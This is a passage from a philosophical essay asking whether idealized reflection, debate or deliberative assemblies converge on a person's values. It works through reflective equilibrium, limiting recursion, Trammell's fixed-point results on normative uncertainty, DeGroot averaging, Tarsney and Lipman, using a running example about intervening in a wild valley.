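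Sen answers that she may choose any maximal option. He discusses the story of Buridan's ass, which starves between two haystacks because it cannot decide which is better. Even if the ass cannot rank them, eating from either is better than starving. Similarly, while Ines hesitates between A and B, she is in effect leaving the valley alone, which all three procedures rank below A.

But a series of permitted choices can end badly. Ines might begin with vets on foot, then switch to driving, since the procedures don't settle which is better. A year later she might abandon the programme, since they also don't settle whether driving is better than doing nothing. She now has no programme, although every procedure ranks vets on foot above doing nothing. To avoid this, she has to compare each new option with those she has already given up, or make a decision and stick to it.

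Another answer is to favour options she can reverse. She can start with vets on foot and let them drive later, but tyre tracks may take decades to disappear. Favouring reversible options is sensible if she expects to learn more. But if the procedures have already finished and still disagree, keeping her options open gains her little, unless the procedures themselves give weight to it.

She could also use a voting rule to break the tie. A is first or second on all three rankings, while the assembly puts B third, so a rule that avoids low rankings would choose A. Another rule might choose B, and she would still have to choose the rule. But if she applies the rule only to A and B, the result will be an option that no other option beats on every procedure, so the arbitrariness is less serious than it would be if a vote decided everything.

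Or she can choose, either by tossing a coin or, as Carlsmith would prefer, by deciding what kind of person to be. She would first want to know that the question is indeterminate. If debate would eventually settle on A, the three procedures would agree, and tossing a coin now might commit her to a mistake. But she may not be able to tell today whether a disagreement will last forever or end after another century of thought.

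## Whether one line of reflection ever stops changing its verdict

Debate and the assembly can permanently agree or disagree only if each reaches a lasting verdict. If the verdict of Ines's solitary reflection keeps changing, there is no lasting verdict to compare with the assembly's. A defender of convergence therefore has to show that a single procedure converges before asking whether several converge on the same verdict.

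### Four courses a verdict can take

Ines's weight *w* can follow any of four courses as she reflects.

| Course | Her weight at successive stages | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Settling | 0.4, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, … | 0.7 |
| Approaching a value without reaching it | 0.7, 0.65, 0.633, 0.625, … | 0.6 |
| Cycling | 0.7, 0.3, 0.7, 0.3, … | none |
| Drifting | 0.5, 0.62, 0.41, 0.77, … | none |

A verdict cycles if, from some stage on, it keeps repeating the same sequence containing two or more different answers. It drifts if it neither converges nor cycles. A yes-or-no verdict must settle, cycle or drift.

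A mind that has a fixed number of possible states, receives no new information and involves no chance must eventually return to an earlier state. From there it will do exactly what it did before, so its verdict either settles or cycles. But a memory of only 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so the first repetition may take a very long time. Idealizers also usually let the person gain memory and information without limit, in which case she may never return to an earlier state.

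A verdict that keeps changing can look very stable. Suppose each objection to Ines's current view takes her as long to find as all her earlier reflection took. She decides to start the programme in year 1, changes her mind in year 2, changes it back in year 4, and changes it again in years 8, 16, 32 and so on. In year 2047 she has held the same view for 1,024 years, and in year 2048 she gives it up. After her initial decision, she changes her mind only 19 times in the first million years, and the gaps keep growing, but she never settles. Counting how often she has held each view wouldn't help either, because the share of years in which she has favoured the programme keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds.

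Smaller and smaller revisions don't guarantee convergence either. Suppose Ines changes her weight by 1/*n* in year *n*, moving up until she reaches about 0.9, then down until she reaches about 0.1, then up again. From any year onward, the fractions 1/*n* add up to more than any fixed number, so she can always cross again. If she starts up from 0.1 in year one million, when she changes her weight by only a millionth, she reaches 0.9 around year 2.2 million. Her weight would converge if each revision were at most half the size of the one before, because the revisions after any given one could then never add up to more than that one. A choice among finitely many options would also settle if she never returned to an option she had rejected. Both are substantial assumptions about how people reflect.

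### Peirce, Quine and the need for a measure of nearness

The hope that inquiry has a final result is older than idealizing subjectivism. In "How to Make Our Ideas Clear" (1878), the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce defined truth as the opinion that everyone who investigates is fated to agree on in the end. One of his examples was the speed of light, which some scientists measured by watching the moons of Jupiter and others with apparatus on the ground. Their results differed at first but moved closer together as they improved their methods.

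W. V. Quine criticized this account in *Word and Object* (1960). He took Peirce to mean that truth is the theory that scientists would approach as a limit if they applied scientific method to experience forever. A sequence has a limit only if its members get nearer to something, and Quine objected that "nearer than" is defined for numbers but not for theories. Peirce's example avoids this difficulty because the speed of light is a number.

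*Quine and the limit assumption in Peirce's theory of truth* (1998) replies that Quine's own epistemology can supply the missing definition. If so, Quine must either give up that epistemology or accept that Peirce was partly right.

Some limits require no measure of nearness between whole theories. Suppose that, for every claim, there is a stage after which Ines always accepts it or always rejects it. Her final outlook can then consist of all the claims that she eventually accepts for good. But this outlook can be odd. Suppose she always believes that some number of starving cubs would justify the programme. In year 1 she decides that one cub is too few, in year 2 that two are too few, and so on. She never contradicts herself, because the right number may always be larger than any she has considered. Each of these judgments settles, yet in her final outlook, which she did not hold at any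 stage, some number is enough but every particular number is too few.

The distance between Ines's weights in different years can be measured, but whether they converge can depend on the scale. Suppose the weight *w* she gives to relieving suffering in year *n* is *n*/(*n* + 1), so it goes 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and approaches 1. The amount of wildness she would give up to relieve one unit of suffering is *w*/(1 − *w*), which equals *n*. Her weight therefore converges while her exchange rate grows without limit. At the limiting weight of 1, wildness counts for nothing, although she gives it some weight in every year of her reflection.

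The natural measure of the distance between two rankings is the number of pairs they order differently. There are only 24 strict rankings of four options, so a ranking that converges by this measure must eventually stop changing. But the measure gives every pair equal weight, so swapping Ines's two best options counts as much as swapping her two worst, even though only her best options matter to what she does.

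The distance between two moral theories or personal ideals is harder to measure. Carlsmith's classical and negative utilitarians support the same charities but want very different things done with the universe. The distance between their theories depends on which cases one counts and how much each case matters, and those are evaluative questions too. If Ines's verdict is an entire moral outlook, she may have to make a value judgment before she can say whether it is converging.

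Quine had another objection, which doesn't depend on nearness. He thought that even if there were a single best final theory, most sentences have meaning only within a theory, so one can't look up a sentence from today's theory in the final one. Carlsmith's being with a brain the size of a galaxy raises a similar difficulty, because it thinks in concepts that Carlsmith can't grasp. If a later Ines no longer used the concept of wildness, it would be unclear what her reflection implied about *w*. Such changes are less of a problem for a practical question, since she could still say whether vets should enter the valley even if she described her reasons differently.

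### Reflection that never reaches equilibrium

If reflection is a search for reflective equilibrium, it may never end, because a revision that removes one conflict among a person's judgments and principles may create two others. Ines starts with finitely many conflicts, so she would eventually run out if each revision removed at least one and created none. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, also require a person's position to have support from background theories, such as a theory of when intuitions are reliable. Those theories need justification in turn, which gives her more to reconcile. Beisbart and Brun accept that the process may never reach equilibrium.

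Daniel Bonevac criticized the method in "Reflection Without Equilibrium" (2004). Beisbart and Brun cite him on the order in which people resolve conflicts. A person with limited time and memory has to resolve some conflicts before others, without knowing whether a different order would have led her to a different equilibrium. She can't check every order, since even ten conflicts can be resolved in 3,628,800 orders, assuming that resolving one never creates another.

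Beisbart and Brun reply that every theory of justification faces this problem, since no simple rule could tell people with limited resources exactly what to do. They add that ideal agents could explore all the orders and find one that led to a best final state. An idealized Ines may be such an agent, so limited resources need not be a problem for her. But several final states might tie for best, and more resources would not break the tie.

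Ines might also never reach a final state. Suppose she believes that she should feed a starving dog, that she should leave the starving foxes alone, and that there is no relevant difference between the two cases. Any two of these convictions are compatible, but the three together are not. She gives up whichever one she has gone longest without vividly considering. At first she gives up the conviction about the foxes. Then she walks through the valley, which revives it, so she gives up the claim that the cases are alike. Seeing a fox beside a dog revives that claim, and she gives up her conviction about the dog. Meeting another starving dog revives that conviction, and she gives up the one about the foxes again. This cycle can repeat for ever, with Ines favouring the programme at one step in three.

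Ines's remaining convictions fit together after each revision, so in one sense she keeps reaching equilibrium. The forum comment *A couple of quick points about “reflective equilibrium”* notes that some writers use the term for a temporary state of coherence, and others for a stable state reached after considering every moral argument. Ines has only the temporary kind, and she may not have even that by David Lewis's standard, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes. Lewis said there is no real equilibrium if our theories conflict with what we can't help thinking outside the philosophy room, and Ines can't help thinking about the foxes differently when she is in the valley.

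A defender of the method could say that Ines would notice that she keeps reviving whichever conviction she has just been reminded of, and might decide to ignore how vivid each conviction is. That would stop this loop, but she would still have three incompatible convictions and would need some other reason to give one up. Without such a reason, she could stop only by choosing, as Carlsmith thinks people sometimes must.

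Another defence treats equilibrium as an ideal. Beisbart and Brun suggest that people can make progress by getting closer to it even if they never reach it, since most of its requirements, though not consistency, come in degrees. This is a good answer to the question of how well justified someone's views are, but it helps much less if the final verdict is supposed to determine what is valuable for Ines. Her views could become a little more systematic every year while her verdict on the programme kept changing, because there may be excellent systems of views both for and against it.

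How serious these difficulties are depends on the details of the method. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (2023) argues that, because of these details, people with the same starting point may not share an equilibrium, even if each person has only one. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turn one version of the method into a formal model, and their first computer simulations show that a consistent specification is possible. But revision can stop at different points, or never stop, depending on its rules, so anyone who assumes that the method ends has to say which rules she means.

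### A final answer without a final signal

Even if Ines's verdict settles, she may never know that it has. E. Mark Gold's "Limiting Recursion" and Hilary Putnam's "Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski", both published in 1965, describe methods that work this way. Such a method gives a guess at every stage and can change it only finitely many times. The guess it settles on is correct, but it need not give any sign that the last change has happened.

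The standard example is the question whether a computer program will ever stop running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no computer program can correctly answer this question for every program in a finite time. Yet a simple method gets every case right in the limit. It guesses that the program will run forever, runs it, and changes the guess if the program stops. The method changes its guess at most once, and its final guess is always right. But even after the program has run for a thousand years, the method gives no sign of whether the program will stop tomorrow. If the method could always signal when it had made its final guess, it would be the kind of program that Turing proved impossible.

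Ines could sometimes do better if she knew more about her own reflection. If she knew that she would change her mind at most three times, she could be sure after the third change that her verdict was final, but not after the second, since a third might still come.

Ines can't rely on anyone else to infer from her past verdicts whether she will settle. Suppose a watcher sees each verdict and then guesses whether she will ever settle, and may revise this guess any finite number of times as long as the last guess is right. No watcher can succeed with every possible sequence of verdicts, because one possible sequence flips whenever the watcher has just guessed "she will settle" and stays the same whenever the watcher has just guessed "she won't". If the watcher's final guess is that she will settle, her verdict flips for ever, and if it is that she won't, her verdict never changes again. Real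 reflection need not follow this pattern, and a watcher who understood how Ines's mind worked might do much better than one who saw only her verdicts.

There can still be a fact about what is valuable for Ines. If her verdict would settle on starting the programme, an idealizing subjectivist can say that she should start it, even if no version of her ever knows that the verdict is final. Similarly, a claim can be superassertible in Wright's sense without anyone knowing that its warrant will last. There are also many ordinary facts that no one can discover.

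The comparison with computing is imperfect, however, because whether a program stops doesn't depend on anyone's guesses. The last guess is right only if it matches that independent fact. On the subjectivist's view, Ines's last verdict is right because reflection ends there. If her verdict never settles, a realist can say she keeps missing the truth about the valley, but a subjectivist who defines value by the limit must say there is no fact on that question for her to miss. Someone in year 2047 of the doubling example therefore can't tell whether she has found what is valuable for her or whether there is nothing to find.

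She also has to act at some stage, and soon if cubs are starving while she thinks. Even if she knows that her final verdict would be right, she can't infer from that how much to trust her present one.

### Whether a larger process can always be built

Carlsmith could always add more copies to his ten or let them think for longer. He compared the search for a final process to a game of naming the largest number, which no one can win because another player can always add one.

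A subjectivist who appeals to a limit doesn't have to name the longest period of reflection, just as a mathematician can say that 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … adds up to 1 without naming a last fraction. This answers the complaint that every stopping point is arbitrary, provided that the verdict converges and that the process can be extended in only one way.

Carlsmith's process can grow in at least two ways, since he can add copies as well as years. Suppose that *c* copies of Ines who reflect for *n* years arrive at the weight *c*/(*c* + *n*). The weight approaches 0 if the number of copies is fixed and the years increase, and 1 if the number of years is fixed and the copies increase. If the number of copies always equals the number of years, the weight stays at 0.5. Each way of enlarging the process therefore leads to a different limit.

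To avoid this, the subjectivist can require a single value *L* that the verdict stays near whenever the numbers of copies and years are both large enough. For every margin ε > 0, there must be some *C* and *N* such that the verdict of *c* copies after *n* years is within ε of *L* for all *c* ≥ *C* and *n* ≥ *N*. If so, the order in which she adds copies and years doesn't matter. But this condition is much more demanding than convergence over time alone, and reflecting for longer with the same number of copies could never show that it holds.

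The condition also assumes that processes can be compared by size. A hundred copies thinking for a thousand years is clearly a larger process than ten copies thinking for a hundred years. It is less clear whether a debate among a hundred copies is larger than an assembly of ten delegates with better rules. If neither is an enlarged version of the other, and no third process enlarges both, then "as the process grows" doesn't specify a single direction in which to take the limit.

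Even with one direction, someone could ask for a stage of reflection after all the finite ones. Suppose a later version of Ines could survey the entire endless record of her reflection. She might see that she held the same verdict from year 400 onwards only because she never questioned a particular assumption, and she might then reject it. The subjectivist could reply that no process of reflection can include a stage after infinitely many others. But the subjectivist's theory already appeals to what Ines would think under conditions that no one could bring about, so it needs a further reason to exclude this one.

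## Whether checking a method at ever higher levels settles the answer

A version of Ines who surveys the whole record of her reflection adds a level of checking rather than more years of thought, and another version could check that check. A defender of convergence can hope that, past some level, further checks also stop changing the answer.

The most exact results bearing on this hope come from a related problem, namely what people should do when they are unsure which moral theory or which rule for taking risks is correct.

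### The regress of deciding how to decide

Suppose Ines can spend this year's money in one of two ways. A new vaccine is equally likely to protect the foxes, which would be worth 1, or to do nothing, which would be worth 0. Putting out food is certain to do some good, worth 1/3. If Ines goes by *expected value*, the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities, the vaccine is worth 1/2 and she should buy it. A more cautious rule averages the expected value and the worst possible value. On that rule, the vaccine is worth only 1/4, so she should put out food.

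Suppose she finds the two rules equally credible. She needs a rule for choosing under this new uncertainty, and she could use either of the same two. If she is unsure which to use, she needs a rule for that uncertainty too, and so on. She may never reach a level at which she is certain.

Some philosophers think this regress makes it pointless to look for rules about such uncertainty. Brian Weatherson avoids the regress by denying that any way of responding to uncertainty about norms is right or wrong. Andrew Sepielli hoped that each step up would permanently rule out at least one option, so that a person with finitely many options would eventually know what to do, but he left the proof for later. Philip Trammell's "Fixed-point solutions to the regress problem in normative uncertainty" (2021), published in *Synthese*, proves that a person can be uncertain at every level and still have a single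 answer. A *fixed point* is something that a further step leaves unchanged, such as a value that stays the same when Ines moves up another level.

### Trammell's first theorem

Trammell uses the term *subjective choiceworthiness* for how good an act is as a choice for someone with Ines's evidence and all her uncertainties. According to his Theorem 1, each of her options has exactly one such value if she meets six conditions.

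She must be able to place acts on a cardinal scale, where the sizes of differences are meaningful, as they are for temperature, and all the rules she considers must use this same scale. She must give positive probability to only finitely many rules. Each rule must be *complete*, so that it assigns a value to every act whatever she believes about the possible values one level down. Each must also be *continuous*, so that slightly different inputs lead to slightly different outputs. A rule that counted an act as worthless once its expected value fell below 0.4 would not be continuous, because a drop from 0.401 to 0.399 would sharply change its output.

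Her fifth commitment is the *Analog Principle*, which holds that whichever rule is correct for uncertainty about the world is also correct for uncertainty about rules, at every level. Trammell bases it on an argument by William MacAskill. If Ines doesn't know which act is best, it seems odd that the right response should depend on whether her ignorance concerns foxes or norms. Accepting the principle means that the probability she gives a rule is the same at every level.

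The argument relies mainly on the *Dominance Principle*. Let *m*ₖ and *M*ₖ be the lowest and highest values that an act has on the level-*k* rules an agent takes seriously. If they are equal, the act has that value. If they differ, the act's value lies strictly between them, so she must reject any higher-level rule that would put it at or beyond either end of the range.

The proof tracks this range from one level to the next. Each level produces values strictly inside the range below, so the lowest value, *m*ₖ, keeps rising and the highest, *M*ₖ, keeps falling until they meet. If they never meet, each still approaches a limit, because neither can pass the other. Suppose these limits differ, and are 0.4 and 0.6. If Ines applied her rules to a set of values spread from 0.4 to 0.6, the Dominance Principle would lift the lowest result above 0.4, perhaps to 0.43. Since her rules are continuous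 and the same at every level, any values close enough to that set would also produce a lowest result near 0.43. Her values come that close at some finite level. The lowest value one level up would then be above 0.4, which contradicts the assumption that it approaches 0.4 from below. So the two limits are equal, and their common value is how choiceworthy the act is for her.

### A tie that no level reveals

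The vaccine example is Trammell's, moved to the valley. At level 1, the vaccine is worth 1/2 on the expected-value rule and 1/4 on the cautious rule. At level 2, Ines applies both rules to these two numbers. The expected-value rule gives their average. The cautious rule averages that result with the lower number, which gives a quarter of the higher number plus three quarters of the lower one.

| Level | Expected-value rule | Cautious rule | Gap |
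|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.3125 | 0.0625 |
| 3 | 0.34375 | 0.328125 | 0.015625 |

Each level cuts the gap to a quarter of its size. To find the limit, call the higher value *h* and the lower one *l*. The quantity *h* + 2*l* is 1 at level 1, and it stays the same at every level, since (*h*/2 + *l*/2) + 2(*h*/4 + 3*l*/4) = *h* + 2*l*. If both values converge to *v*, then 3*v* = 1, so *v* is 1/3.

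The vaccine is therefore exactly as good a choice as putting out food. But at every finite level, the expected-value rule favours the vaccine and the cautious rule favours the food, so Ines would face the same conflict even after a thousand levels. Sepielli's hope fails here because no step up eliminates an option. Ines can discover the tie only by doing the algebra, which takes a few lines. So a regress can have a definite outcome that nobody would reach by working through its levels, but that someone may be able to prove directly.

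### Beyond the finite levels

Without continuity or the Analog Principle, the range may keep shrinking but never narrow to a single value. Suppose it starts as the interval from 0 to 1. The first level removes a quarter of its width, the second a ninth of what is left, the third a sixteenth, and so on. The width falls to 3/4, 2/3, 5/8 and 3/5, and approaches 1/2. Every level obeys the Dominance Principle, but there is less compromise at each higher level. If the range shrinks equally from both sides, the act's value could still be anything from 1/4 to 3/4 after all the finite levels.

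Someone could then propose that Ines take the midpoint, and someone more cautious could propose 0.4. If she is unsure which to choose, the regress starts again above all the finite levels. Mathematicians number such levels with *ordinals*. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after all the whole numbers. It is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, and there are always more after those.

Trammell's Theorem 2 covers this longer hierarchy. If Ines accepts the Dominance Principle and takes seriously only finitely many complete rules at each ordinal level, every act has exactly one value for her. She no longer needs continuity or the Analog Principle. This is because, as long as the range has any width, going up another level raises its lower end past at least one fraction, and the lower end never passes the same fraction twice. All the fractions fit in a single endless list, but there are too many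 ordinal levels to pair each one with a different fraction. The range must therefore eventually shrink to a single value.

This removes two strong assumptions, but it makes the answer depend on beliefs about rules at levels beyond every finite one, and few people have any opinion about those rules. In the example above, the finite levels leave every value from 1/4 to 3/4 open, and the final value depends on what Ines believes about the rules beyond them. The theorem guarantees an answer for someone who has such opinions, but it gives no reason to expect two people who agree at every finite level to have the same answer.

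### Stubborn rules

Trammell calls a rule *compromising* if it satisfies the Dominance Principle and *stubborn* if it does not. The best-known stubborn rule values an act by its worst possible result. Because this rule always picks the lowest value in the range, that value never rises.

The worst-case rule can determine the limit even if a person thinks it is very unlikely to be right. Suppose an act has a 99 per cent chance of being worth 1 and a 1 per cent chance of being worth 0. At every level, Ines is 99 per cent confident in expected value and 1 per cent confident in the worst-case rule. At level 1 the act is worth 0.99 on the first rule and 0 on the second. At level 2 the expected value is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98, and the worst case is still 0. At level *k* the expected value is 0.99ᵏ, which is about 0.37 at level 100 and falls below 0.0001 at level 917. From there on, even the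 expected-value rule ranks the act below an alternative that is certain to be worth 0.0001. In the limit the act is worth 0, the same as an act certain to achieve nothing.

Trammell finds this deeply counterintuitive, and he is surely right. Yet the values do converge, because the top of the range falls to the bottom, so convergence does not guarantee a sensible answer.

If Ines also gives some credence at every level to the best-case rule, which values an act by its best possible result, the top of the range never falls either. The range stays at 0 to 1 after any number of levels, finite or infinite, however small her credence in the two extreme rules.

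Trammell admits that he can't fully rule out stubborn rules, but he points out that compromise can spread too. If only compromising rules are live possibilities at, say, every tenth level, those levels may be enough to close the range, even if stubborn rules are present at all the others. This is correct, but it is hard to see why anyone would give the worst-case rule no credence at level 10 after taking it seriously at level 9. The Analog Principle rules this out by requiring the same credences at every level.

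### A ranking that flips at every level

MacAskill's 2014 doctoral thesis contains a case with two acts, A and B, in which going up a level exactly reverses the situation. With probability 18/23, A is worth 0 and B is worth 1. With probability 5/23, A is worth 4 and B is worth 0.

The agent has credence 18/23 in the expected-value rule, on which A is worth 20/23 and B is worth 18/23. She has credence 5/23 in a square-root rule. That rule takes the square root of the amount by which an act beats the worse of the two in each possible state of the world, then averages these roots over the states. On this rule A is worth 10/23 and B is worth 18/23.

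MacAskill allowed her to rescale these results by subtracting a constant from the values of both acts under each rule and multiplying all the values by a common factor. She subtracts the lower value in each pair, which leaves A ahead by 2/23 on the expected-value rule and B ahead by 8/23 on the square-root rule. She then multiplies everything by 23/2 to get the last two columns.

| Act | Level 0, probability 18/23 | Level 0, probability 5/23 | Level 1 rescaled, credence 18/23 | Level 1 rescaled, credence 5/23 |
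|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

A and B have swapped places. If she does the same at the next level, they swap back, and so on forever. Here the verdict cycles through levels of checking rather than stages of thought.

Trammell replies that she may not subtract a different constant for each rule. He takes a value at any level to be a claim about how choiceworthy the act would be for her if she knew that the claim was true. All such claims belong on one scale, so she may change the scale only for all of them at once. He also objects to the square-root rule because its results depend on an arbitrary choice of unit. On the scale above, A is worth twice as much under the expected-value rule as under the square-root rule, but it would be worth the same under both if she had used units four times as large.

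The reply succeeds if there is a common scale. Trammell assumes one rather than deriving it from anything weaker. He argues that it fits how people think about choices, since going to a slightly worse doctor is closer to going to the best one than to staying at home. But his theorems depend on this assumption, because one value lies "between" two others only if all three are on the same scale.

### Repeated averaging

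The shrinking range closely resembles something found in the study of group opinion. In the statistician Morris DeGroot's (1974) model, each member of a group has an opinion, which may be a probability distribution or a single estimate. Each person repeatedly replaces her opinion with a weighted average of her own and her neighbours' opinions, using the same weights every time, as Wolitzky (2022) explains in *The DeGroot Learning Model*.

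Suppose solitary reflection brings Ines to *w* = 0.9 and debate brings her to 0.3. The solitary Ines gives her own result a weight of 0.8 and the debater's 0.2. The debater gives the solitary result 0.4 and her own 0.6. After one round of averaging they are at 0.78 and 0.54, after two at 0.732 and 0.636, and after three at about 0.713 and 0.674. Both converge to 0.7, because the solitary Ines's starting value has two thirds of the influence on the limit and the debater's has one third.

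Whether two people reach agreement depends on the sum of the weights they give each other. If the first gives the second a weight of *a* and the second gives the first a weight of *b*, each round multiplies the gap between them by 1 − *a* − *b*, which is 0.4 here. They reach agreement whenever *a* + *b* is more than 0 and less than 2. If both weights are 0, they stay at 0.9 and 0.3. If both are 1, they swap views every round forever. If only *a* is 0, they meet at the first person's view. In the same way, a rule that assigns no weight to other rules but receives a little at every level determines the final result.

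A larger group will reach consensus if everyone gives some weight to herself and at least one member receives weight from all the others, directly or through a chain of people. Two camps that ignore each other may each reach agreement internally but still disagree with each other. The online guide *DeGroot model* states the test using the eigenvalues of the table of weights, which are the factors by which a round of averaging multiplies certain patterns of opinion. The group reaches consensus if one eigenvalue equals 1 and all the others are smaller in absolute size. The eigenvalues are 1 and 0.4 in the example, and 1 and −1 for the two people who swap places. The guide notes that a little self-trust can fix cases that fail to converge.

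Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner, in *Rational Consensus in Science and Society* (1981), used similar mathematics to argue about what people ought to believe. They took the weights to measure how much people respect one another's judgment. At the first level, people judge one another's reliability on the question itself. At the next, they judge how well each person judges reliability, and so on. People who keep giving each other some respect at every level would then be committed to the consensus their own weights produce.

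The levels help answer the objection that repeated averaging seems to count the same opinion again and again. After one round the debater's 0.54 already includes the solitary Ines's view, so the debater seems to have no reason to move further towards her. If each level concerns a different question, there may be a reason. But people's respect for one another may then differ from level to level, and it can shrink too fast for them to reach agreement. If the weights the two give each other add up to 1/4 at the first level, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, their disagreement never falls below half its original size.

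Even when averaging works, the result depends partly on the weights. If the solitary Ines gave the debater a weight of 0.5 and the debater gave her only 0.1, they would meet at 0.4 instead of 0.7, and the valley would stay wild. When people estimate the age of a rock, some weights are better than others because some of the people know more about rocks. It is less clear what would make one of these weightings better for Ines.

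### Tarsney's alternative to a fixed point

Trammell's answer to the regress requires Ines to accept the Dominance Principle, and he concedes that people may rarely or never be certain of it. If she doubts it, she seems to need a rule for handling that doubt as well. In *Metanormative Regress* (2024), the philosopher Christian Tarsney concludes that at least one rule must apply to people whatever they believe about it, a view he calls *externalism*. Internalists hold instead that a rule can bind someone only if she believes it, or at least believes what it implies about her options.

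Tarsney's argument concerns an agent for whom reasoning takes no time or effort but who may still be unsure about norms, so more time to think would not help her. Suppose every rule binds only those who believe it, and she gives some credence at every level to a rule that forbids each of her options. To act on any rule despite her doubts, she needs a higher rule that allows for those doubts, but she has doubts about that one too, so she may never rationally do anything. Tarsney finds this unacceptable and rejects the assumption that every rule binds only those who believe it.

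Tarsney grants that convergence would rescue the internalist, but doubts that it is common enough. "My Favourite Theory", the rule that people should follow whichever moral theory they find most probable, is stubborn in Trammell's sense. If Ines had 60 per cent credence in a theory on which an act was worth 0.9 and 40 per cent in one on which it was worth 0.3, the act's value under this rule would be 0.9. Many moral theories don't use a cardinal scale, and some are incomplete. Tarsney also thinks that an ideal reasoner should take infinitely many rules seriously, with no limit on the values they assign. If the candidate values for an act included every positive and negative whole number, any number would lie strictly between two others, so the Dominance Principle would exclude nothing.

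Tarsney stops the regress at one rule, a version of the *enkratic principle*, instead of at a fixed point. The principle roughly requires people to act on their own beliefs about what they have most reason to do. His simple example of a full version is the rule of maximizing expected choiceworthiness. Under that rule, Ines should buy the vaccine because 1/2 is more than 1/3, and her sympathy for the cautious rule makes no difference. On Trammell's theory, the same credences produce a tie.

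Tarsney argues against stopping one level lower and ignoring people's moral uncertainty altogether, using a case from Abelard Podgorski. A safe option is worth 0, and a risky option has an even chance of each of two outcomes. On one moral theory, the first outcome is worth 1 and the second −2. On a rival theory, the values are reversed. The risky option therefore has an expected value of −0.5 on either theory alone. But if the agent also knows that the first theory is true exactly when the first outcome will occur, the risky option is certain to be worth 1. A rule that considered only the true moral theory would still require her to choose the safe option.

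Tarsney also argues that the stopping point is not arbitrary. He holds that rationality consists in responding properly to one's beliefs about reasons, and that a belief about what rationality requires is not a belief about reasons. He adds that if an option were rational just because someone believed it was, nobody could be wrong about rationality, and beliefs about it would have nothing to be about. This is a strong argument for some limit to self-approval, but the case for this particular limit depends on accepting that people have beliefs about reasons that are independent of the rule.

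### A list of options that contains every check

An earlier result by the economist Barton Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, concerns the effort and difficulty of thinking. Suppose someone can take 100 dollars or a prize that is worth nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and 200 dollars otherwise. She has all the information she needs, but she hasn't worked out what it implies. So she can also test the number herself, buy a book of methods, or try to find out in some other way. She may be unsure how well these options would work, and she can look into that too.

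Lipman starts with a set of actions and adds every procedure for resolving the person's uncertainty about them. He then adds her uncertainty about those procedures, every procedure for resolving that uncertainty, and so on. A fixed point would be a set of options that already includes every way of investigating the options in it.

In general, the finite levels don't reach a fixed point. After all of them, a new procedure becomes possible, which performs a calculation from level 1, then level 2, then level 3, and so on. It does not belong to any finite level because it draws on all of them. Lipman proves that a long enough sequence of ordinal levels does reach a fixed point, assuming a limit on how much a single calculation can reveal. Without that limit, the person could ask any yes-or-no question about which state of the world is actual, and there are always more such questions than states.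 Each enlarged set of options would then bring uncertainty that the existing states could not represent.

Lipman's fixed point is a complete list of options, whereas Trammell's is a single value. Lipman assumes that once the list is complete, the person chooses whatever seems best to her, though he allows that she may be badly wrong about what is best. He also takes her impressions at each level as given, so someone with different impressions could have an equally complete list and choose differently from it. But the person in his model never has to think through the levels. The economist uses them to describe her, and a subjectivist could likewise use levels of checking to describe Ines's values without supposing that she goes through them herself.

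### From uncertain norms to procedures that constitute value

Trammell writes in realist terms, though he hopes that his results will interest people with other views. In those terms, Ines's two rules for valuing the vaccine are competing claims, and her credences measure how likely she thinks each is to be true. On idealizing subjectivism, solitary reflection and the assembly are not competing reports about the valley, so it is unclear what claim a 70 per cent credence in solitary reflection would be about. Ines could instead weight each procedure by how far she identifies with it, and the arithmetic would be the same. But she would need a reason to combine these weights as if they were probabilities.

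Part of the Dominance Principle is plausible here too. If every sound procedure sets *w* from 0.3 to 0.7, it is hard to see what could make 0.9 the right weight for her. The demand for strict compromise is much less plausible, since a panel reviewing her procedures might reasonably approve one and reject the rest.

A review can also produce an answer outside the range. If all of Ines's procedures ended between 0.6 and 0.7 but relied on her week with the starving cubs, a panel that discounted that week might move the answer to 0.4. This cannot happen in Trammell's hierarchy, because the person's evidence stays the same at every level and each level only combines the values below it. Ratification is useful because it involves new thought, which can uncover mistakes that all the lower levels shared, but new thought also removes the guarantee that the range will shrink.

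The other conditions are also doubtful for procedures of reflection. A procedure that cycles is not complete, because it has no verdict to pass up to the next level. An assembly that adopts whichever of two proposals is closer to its chair's view is not continuous. If the chair favours 0.6 and the proposals are 0.3 and 0.9, a tiny change to either proposal can switch the result from one to the other. The Analog Principle may do better, because the same person would do the checking at every level, but what she learns from one check might change how she conducts the next. Ines's ranking of vets, driving and quarries, unlike *w*, is also not a number on a fixed scale.

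The theorems are still of some use to a subjectivist, because the mathematics doesn't require an independent truth. If each level of checking combined the verdicts below it by rules that met Trammell's conditions, the levels would converge on a single *w*, whether or not there was a fact about the valley to discover. The weights would help determine that *w*, as they did when the solitary Ines and the debater converged on 0.7 or 0.4. A stubborn procedure could also still determine the result. If every level gave 1 per cent of the weight to a procedure that endorsed only itself and always returned *w* = 0, *w* would fall to 0.

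A subjectivist could end the regress by copying Tarsney and declaring that one procedure determines Ines's values whatever she thinks of it. But Tarsney can explain why his rule has this status, because it tells people how to respond to their beliefs about reasons, and those beliefs can be right or wrong independently of the rule. On idealizing subjectivism, Ines has no reasons concerning the valley until some procedure supplies them, so the subjectivist would need another explanation of why that procedure, rather than the assembly, has authority over her.

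## Which procedures count, and what their agreement would show

If all the procedures that count reached the same verdict, none of them would need special authority over Ines. But someone has to decide which procedures count, and that decision largely determines whether they agree.

### How wide the candidate class should be

Suppose the candidate class contains solitary reflection in the valley, solitary reflection in a city flat, and solitary reflection with an extra hour's sleep, and these end at 0.70, 0.71 and 0.69. Ines learns little from their agreement, since the assembly would still have ended at 0.3. In the extreme case, the class has only one member, so agreement is guaranteed whatever its verdict.

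At the other extreme, the class contains every process that could change a person's attitudes, including brainwashing and blows to the head. For any weight between 0 and 1, some process in the class would leave Ines with that weight, so these processes can't all lead to the same result.

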